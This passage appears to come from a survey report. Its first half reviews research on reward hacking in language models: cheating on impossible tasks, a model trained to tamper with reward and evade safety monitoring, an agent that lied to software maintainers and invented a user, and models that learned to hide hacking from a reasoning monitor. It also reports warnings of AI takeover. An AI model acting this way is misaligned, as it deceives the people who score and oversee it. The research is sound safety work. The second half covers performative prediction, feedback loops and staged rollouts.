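Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the framing in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. Afterwards, the model described hacking favourably, including its own hacks. But after reinforcement learning, models trained on the documents were more misaligned than hacking models that were not. They scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on an average of ten measures, where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between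 hacking and misalignment instead of breaking it.

### Misalignment that returns with the right cue

A fix that works on ordinary prompts may still fail on others. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Training on the insecure code alone makes the model give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. After training on the mixtures, the model gave such answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled code, a model trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave harmful or deceptive answers 22% of the time.

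Permissive framing had a similar weakness. It prevented misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but even instructions with the opposite meaning could bring those answers back if they resembled the framing. The effect was generally smaller when the model learned from its own outputs or when the training examples included reasoning. Both conditions are closer to Anthropic's training than the other experiments, so the result doesn't show that Anthropic's fix failed. Still, it means developers should also test a model with prompts that resemble those used in training.

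### How often recent models hack

Developers have begun to publish rates for tasks that a model can't complete honestly. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how often each one cheated:

| Impossible task | Instruction | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | No instruction about cheating | 45.0% | 37.5% |
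| Programming | Told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using programs on a screen | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using programs on a screen | Told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every case, and instructions reduced its cheating more. Opus 4.6 cheated more on the screen tasks when told not to, another case of an instruction backfiring.

These tasks are designed to tempt the model to cheat, so the rates are little guide to how often it cheats in ordinary work. If one task in 100 is impossible and a model cheats on 20% of those and on nothing else, it cheats on one task in 500. A company that gives it 10,000 tasks a day would still get 20 false successes a day. The rates also don't distinguish models that exploit a bad test from models that alter it.

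*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, an Anthropic post from August 2026, describes a model that tampered with its reward in simulated tests. Anthropic trained the model, called Hacker-Opus and the same size as its Opus models, on 80 production environments that it knew to be hackable. In the simulated tests, Hacker-Opus also carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tried to evade safety monitoring.

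This bears on Turner's objection that reward shapes a model's habits without becoming its goal. Anthropic concluded that Hacker-Opus does appear to seek reward, but only within the current episode. The company found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward after the episode ended. In the 2025 study, however, hacking did lead to sabotage of safety research, so the wider effect of learning to hack evidently varies between training setups. Because Anthropic chose the environments for being hackable, the result is a warning about what such training can produce and can't be used to estimate how the company's released models behave.

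### Early warning or correctable fault

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human ratings, takes the more alarming view. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*), by which he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and nobody could stop them. He called the chance "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*), and put it at about 10% for the next year alone (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

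The argument is that training rewards a model for a high score rather than for actually helping, and that a more capable model can find more ways to get the score without helping. Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent published malicious code to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainers got in its way, it lied to them and invented a user to support its request. This isn't strictly reward tampering, because the maintainers weren't scoring the agent. But an agent that deceives people to complete a task might also deceive those who judge the result.

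The opposing view is that these are faults of particular training setups that developers can fix. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days. When Jose and Stastny closed the loopholes in their programming environment, training in it didn't make the model misaligned. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that training runs with hacking change a model's weights in unusual directions. Restricting the changes to directions seen in runs without hacking delayed the hacking on mathematics problems but didn't eliminate it.

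Another approach makes reward hacks readable. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used an automatic process to revise a model's written instructions to earn more reward, without changing its weights. In environments with flawed scoring, the revised instructions described the hacks in plain language. The researchers could then delete those passages and keep most of the legitimate performance gains. This helps find loopholes, but it helps less with hacks that ordinary training has already put into the weights.

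All of these fixes depend on someone noticing the fault. If each training environment has a 1% chance of containing an undiscovered loophole, a developer who uses 1,000 environments can expect about ten with loopholes, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 23,000. Later in 2026, in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic tentatively credited updated training environments with improving its models' behaviour. But it also wrote that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, and that its pre-release checks had not revealed how severe the misalignment was.

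Correcting a fault can also teach a model to hide it. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught reward hacking better than one that saw only its actions. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the model learned to keep hacking without mentioning it in its reasoning. The monitor had become another part of the environment that the model could influence, so its reports of clean reasoning were now weak evidence that the model wasn't hacking.

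The evidence that developers can correct a known flaw is much stronger than the evidence that they can keep up with unknown ones. The evidence supports a takeover within three years less directly. A takeover would require a model to seek control that outlasts its task, and Hacker-Opus, which Anthropic trained under conditions that strongly favoured hacking, showed no sign of doing so. But a model gains more from controlling its reward when it plans further ahead, so this result would be less reassuring about agents that developers reward for projects lasting weeks.

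## Whether tests and safety limits set before deployment still hold

Developers usually decide whether to release a model by testing it on data they collected while an older model was in use. If people react to the new model, its release will change the conditions those data describe. How reliable the test result remains depends on how much the data change, and developers can sometimes quantify that reliability.

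### How far a test score can be off

Let θ be the model now in use and θ′ the one that may replace it. The test measures the loss of θ′ on the distribution D(θ), but after the switch θ′ will face D(θ′). Suppose the loss changes by at most M for each unit of change in an example. By the definition of sensitivity from Perdomo and colleagues, examples have to move an average distance of at most L · ‖θ − θ′‖ to turn one distribution into the other, and each example's loss changes by at most M times the distance it moves. Therefore

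|loss in use − loss in the test| ≤ M · L · ‖θ − θ′‖.

With M = 1, L = 0.5 and models 0.2 apart, the test score can be off by up to 0.1. A model with a loss of 0.15 in the test could therefore have a loss anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25 in use.

More test data won't reduce this error, because it isn't a sampling error. The developer can reduce it only by changing the model less in each update or by weakening people's reactions.

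The bound also applies to the average change across the population. If only a fifth of the population changes, an average change of 0.1 means an average change of 0.5 within that fifth.

When reactions jump at a threshold, no finite L exists, so the bound gives no guarantee. In the hospital where all patients are alike, raising predicted survival from 29.9% to 30.1% changes actual survival from 20% to 60%.

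Not every cutoff causes this problem. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) considers a bank that lends to everyone whose credit score is above a cutoff, where getting a loan changes a person's chance of default. Moving the cutoff affects only the applicants whose scores are between the old and new cutoffs. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a loan changes the chance of default by 20 percentage points. Moving the cutoff by 0.05 then affects 5% of applicants and changes the overall default rate by 1 percentage point. If applicants are ten times as concentrated around the cutoff, the same move changes the rate by 10 points. The hospital is the extreme case, because all its patients are at the same point.

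Mahrous and Di Pietro measure the shift by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. This measure also works for error rates, where the first bound fails because a tiny change in an example can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### Data that depend on where the system looks

Sometimes deployment changes which parts of the world get recorded but not the world itself. Police patrols, for example, record crimes mainly in the places they visit. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn that contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day, the police draw a ball, put it back and send an officer to the area it represents. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of that colour.

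Suppose both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The share of patrols sent to area A eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. The police never learn that the crime rates are equal, because an area with more balls gets more visits, and more visits produce more balls.

If an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the share of patrols going to B approaches 100%. A model that predicted crime only in B would then do very well on a test using the police's own records. But the shift is extremely slow when the rates are this close. In the long run, the number of A balls in the urn grows roughly as the number of B balls to the power 10/11. For A's share to fall from a half to a tenth, the number of B balls would have to grow by a factor of about 31 billion.

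Larger differences and shorter memories speed this up. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing per round. Over 1,000 days, patrols converged on the first area, although it had only 56.7% of the incidents. The starting records can also be badly skewed. The historical police data contained 609 incidents for the first area but only 7 for another area with an estimated 2.36 incidents a day.

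Residents' crime reports don't depend on where the patrols go, so including them reduces the error. If the police give reported and discovered crimes equal weight, and both reflect the true rates, the paper's formula gives the first area a share of about 60% instead of 56.7%.

The police can correct for this by discarding a share of each area's discovered crimes equal to the share of patrols sent there. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police discard 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. The chance that a patrol goes to A, discovers a crime and has it kept is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 times A's crime rate. For B, it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 times B's crime rate. The mix of new balls therefore depends only on the crime rates. When Ensign and colleagues filtered the data going into PredPol, a commercial policing program, its simulated predictions fluctuated around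 the correct shares.

If the two crime rates are equal, this procedure discards 82% of the records. The police could instead keep every record and weight each one in inverse proportion to how often they patrol its area. But neither method works for an area that patrols never visit. Both also assume that officers are equally good at discovering crime everywhere. If they record twice as large a share of the crimes in A as in the other area, A's crime rate will still look twice as high relative to the other area's after the correction. The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, the crime rates themselves depend on the policy, and correcting the records can only recover the rates under the current patrols.

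### Trials in which the groups affect each other

A randomised trial can correctly measure a new system's effect on a few users without showing what would happen if everyone used it, because the two groups it compares share one environment. Suppose a main road always takes 30 minutes, and a side road takes 15 minutes plus 0.3 minutes for each percent of drivers who use it. A navigation company that sends a random 1% of drivers down the side road will find that they save almost 15 minutes. If it then sends everyone that way, the trip takes 45 minutes, which is 15 minutes longer than the main road.

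The groups can also affect each other through training data. When both recommenders in a trial learn from the behaviour of both groups, each one's performance depends partly on data the other produced. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. In some of their simulations, it exaggerated how often users accepted an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten.

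Brennan and colleagues also found signs that a change tested in some countries can affect others. They looked at a trial on a large recommender system, which promoted recently published content in a quarter of countries. In the other countries, people whose tastes overlapped more with those of the treated countries watched or read more new content. The recommender probably learned from the treated countries which new items were popular and then recommended them elsewhere. They caution that this comparison isn't fully rigorous.

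Shared data can even make the worse algorithm win. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, use the example of a platform that recommends two cleaning companies, one of which satisfies 80% of its customers and the other 20%. A greedy algorithm tries each company once and from then on recommends the one with the better average rating. There is a 4% chance that the good company's first customer is dissatisfied and the bad company's first customer is satisfied. The good company's average is then zero and the bad company's can never fall to zero, so the greedy algorithm recommends the bad company forever.

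In a trial with shared data, the other algorithm keeps trying both companies, and its customers' ratings correct the greedy algorithm's mistake. The greedy algorithm benefits from this exploration, while the other algorithm's results suffer because it sends some customers to the worse company. Li, Wang and Wang prove that the greedy algorithm's total shortfall then stays below a constant, while the shortfall of a standard exploring algorithm keeps growing. The greedy algorithm therefore looks better in the trial. Once the platform gives it all the customers, exploration stops, and its expected shortfall grows in proportion to the number of customers. The trial does identify the better algorithm if the worse one's fault is exploring too much, because sharing data doesn't fix that.

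The remedies all have costs:

| Change to the trial | What it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train each algorithm only on its own group's data | Learning from the rival's data | Less training data, which may hurt one algorithm more than the other |
| Also give each group its own set of items | Effects through shared items | Fewer items to recommend |
| Assign whole countries or clusters of similar users | Much of the influence between groups | Less precise results, and some influence remains |
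| Switch everyone back and forth between algorithms | Influence between groups at any one time | Effects carry over from one period to the next |

*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) proposes another option, keeping the shared data but weighting them. A separate model estimates how likely each data point was to come from each group, and each algorithm gives more weight to data that its own group would probably have produced. This can correct for what the algorithms learn from each other's data, but it wouldn't reveal the traffic jam on the side road.

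### Risk limits for data that react

Conformal prediction attaches an error limit to any model's predictions. Suppose a company predicts delivery times and checks them against 99 recent deliveries that it didn't use for training. It sorts the 99 errors by size and finds that the 90th smallest is 12 minutes. It then gives each customer a range of 12 minutes either side of the prediction. If the next delivery comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so the range contains the true time with a probability of at least 90%. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from limiting the chance of a miss to limiting the average of any loss that can only fall as the output becomes more cautious.

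The method needs no assumption about the shape of the data, but the calibration examples have to come from the same source as the new ones. Mahrous and Di Pietro studied the case where that source depends on the model, aiming for ranges that are valid for the data a performatively stable model produces. Their procedure retrains until the model is close to stable, deploys it and then calibrates on fresh data. If the deployed model is a distance ε from the stable one, coverage falls short of its target by at most Lε. With L = 0.5 and ε = 0.04, a 90% range covers at least 88% of cases.

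The amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows with 1/(1 − L)², so it is 4 times as large at L = 0.5 and 100 times as large at L = 0.9. As in the video example, the stable prediction is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, divided by 1 − L. At L = 0.9, feedback therefore turns an error of 0.01 in that part into an error of 0.1 in the prediction. Offsetting this requires estimating that part ten times as precisely, which takes 100 times the data. In an experiment with credit data and simulated reactions, ranges calibrated on old data fell well below 90% coverage as the reactions became stronger, while the new procedure stayed close to 90% by using wider ranges.

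Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that when L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both valid coverage and useful ranges in every environment with that sensitivity. But a developer who stops retraining can calibrate on data from the model in use, and the ordinary guarantee then holds for that model however large L is. This assumes that people react to the model and not to the ranges, and that they have finished reacting when calibration begins.

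Where the limit itself changes people's behaviour, a developer can start from a very cautious setting and relax it step by step. In *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a lender automatically accepts applicants whose predicted risk is low enough and sends the rest to a human. It begins by sending almost everyone to a human. At each step it collects new data and lowers its caution setting from λ to λ′ only if

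observed loss at λ′ + sampling margin + τ(λ − λ′) ≤ α,

where α is the highest loss it will accept. The last term on the left allows for applicants' reactions, in the same way as the bound on test scores. With α = 0.3, a sampling margin of 0.03 and τ = 1.4, lowering the setting by 0.1 requires an observed loss of at most 0.3 − 0.03 − 0.14 = 0.13.

If τ is at least as large as the sensitivity of the losses, every step stays within the limit with a probability the lender chooses in advance. Controlling the average of the worst 10% of losses instead requires a τ ten times as large. Li, Chen and colleagues tested the method on credit data with simulated applicants who made themselves look less risky, and it kept the loss within the limit when τ was large enough. But the sensitivity is usually unknown, so the lender has to estimate it from knowledge of the business. The guarantee no longer holds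 if τ is too low, though setting it too high slows progress.

### Blocked actions and caps on harm

Designers can limit an agent's behaviour by blocking certain actions or by capping the total harm it is expected to cause. If a filter blocks an action in every state, the policy takes that action with probability zero, so every run that contains it has probability zero, whatever the environment's transition probabilities are. A cap on expected harm can stop holding when the environment changes, because expected harm depends on those transition probabilities.

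Suppose a self-driving car may never exceed 30 km/h near a pedestrian crossing, and its designers also require at most 0.1 expected collisions per 1,000 crossings. In tests, someone steps out in front of the car at 1% of crossings, and 1% of those incidents end in a collision, so the car just meets the cap. After a year, pedestrians have learned that these cars usually stop, and they step out at 5% of crossings. Expected collisions rise to 0.5 per 1,000 crossings, five times the cap, even though the car still never exceeds 30 km/h. An engineer who checked only the speed log would miss the problem.

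Small changes in the transitions between states can also add up over a long run. Suppose that, after deployment, each step has a 1 in 2,000 chance of leading to a state where harm occurs at every later step. An agent that caused no harm in tests would then spend an average of about 213 of its first 1,000 steps in that state.

Statistical methods can cap expected harm when only the agent's own behaviour changes. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where developers have data from a policy they know to be safe and want to deploy a more ambitious one. They know how often each policy would take each action, so they can reweight the old data to estimate the new policy's risk. The method then limits how much more often the new policy may take an action than the safe one did. If a risky action causes harm half the time and all others are harmless,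 a 2% cap on expected harm allows the agent to take the risky action 4% of the time.

Prinster and colleagues assume, in a footnote, that the environment is stationary. If deployment raises the risky action's chance of harm from 50% to 80%, taking it 4% of the time causes harm in 3.2% of cases instead of 2%, and the old data would not show this increase. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) covers policies that developers keep updating, but it also requires that developers can quantify the shift in order to reweight the data.

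Many filters also depend on the transitions, because they block actions based on where those actions are predicted to lead. A rule against any move that would cause a collision needs such a prediction, unlike a rule against exceeding 30 km/h. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) studies safety controllers for physical systems, where a threshold calibrated under one policy isn't directly valid for the next. Its method adds a margin for the difference between the two policies. This margin assumes a limit on how much a change of policy can alter the outcome from the same starting point.

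A simple filter also blocks only the specific action it was written for. An agent that can't delete a file may still be able to overwrite it with blanks. Designers therefore have to choose between rules that are certain to hold but may stop preventing harm, and limits on harm that they must keep checking.

### Releasing a system in stages

In a staged rollout, the developer gives the new system to a small share of users and increases that share while measuring the results. Each decision then relies on data from conditions close to those that will follow it. If the models in the first example are 0.2 apart and the developer moves from one to the other in ten equal steps, testing on fresh data each time, each score can be off by at most 0.01, instead of 0.1 when moving in a single step.

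A staged rollout would catch the problem on the side road. The trip takes about 15 minutes when 1% of drivers use the road, 21 minutes at 20% and 30 minutes at 50%, so the company would see the benefit disappear before the road became slower than the alternative. But if traffic on the side road flowed freely until 60% of drivers used it and then came to a standstill, a successful stage at 50% would give no warning.

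A staged rollout can also reveal that a trial was misleading. Li, Wang and Wang suggest watching the average result for all users as the apparent winner's share grows. If the average gets worse, the winner may have been relying on data from its rival's exploration. But on a large platform, even a small group of users on the exploring version can supply a lot of data, so the decline may not appear until the last of them switch.

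Detecting rare harms requires many observations. If a stage includes 3,000 independent uses and none causes harm, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate of harm is below about 1 in 1,000 under that stage's conditions. At a million uses a day, that rate could still mean up to about 1,000 harmful uses daily.

Slow reactions are even harder to handle. If each of five stages lasts two weeks, the system reaches everyone after eight weeks, but pedestrians may take a year to change how they cross the road. The company can detect a rise in collisions if it keeps counting them and not just violations of the speed rule. But by then there may be no comparable city without the cars, which makes it hard to tell how much of the rise they caused. Withdrawing the cars may not restore the old conditions, since people who have stopped looking before they cross may take time to start again.
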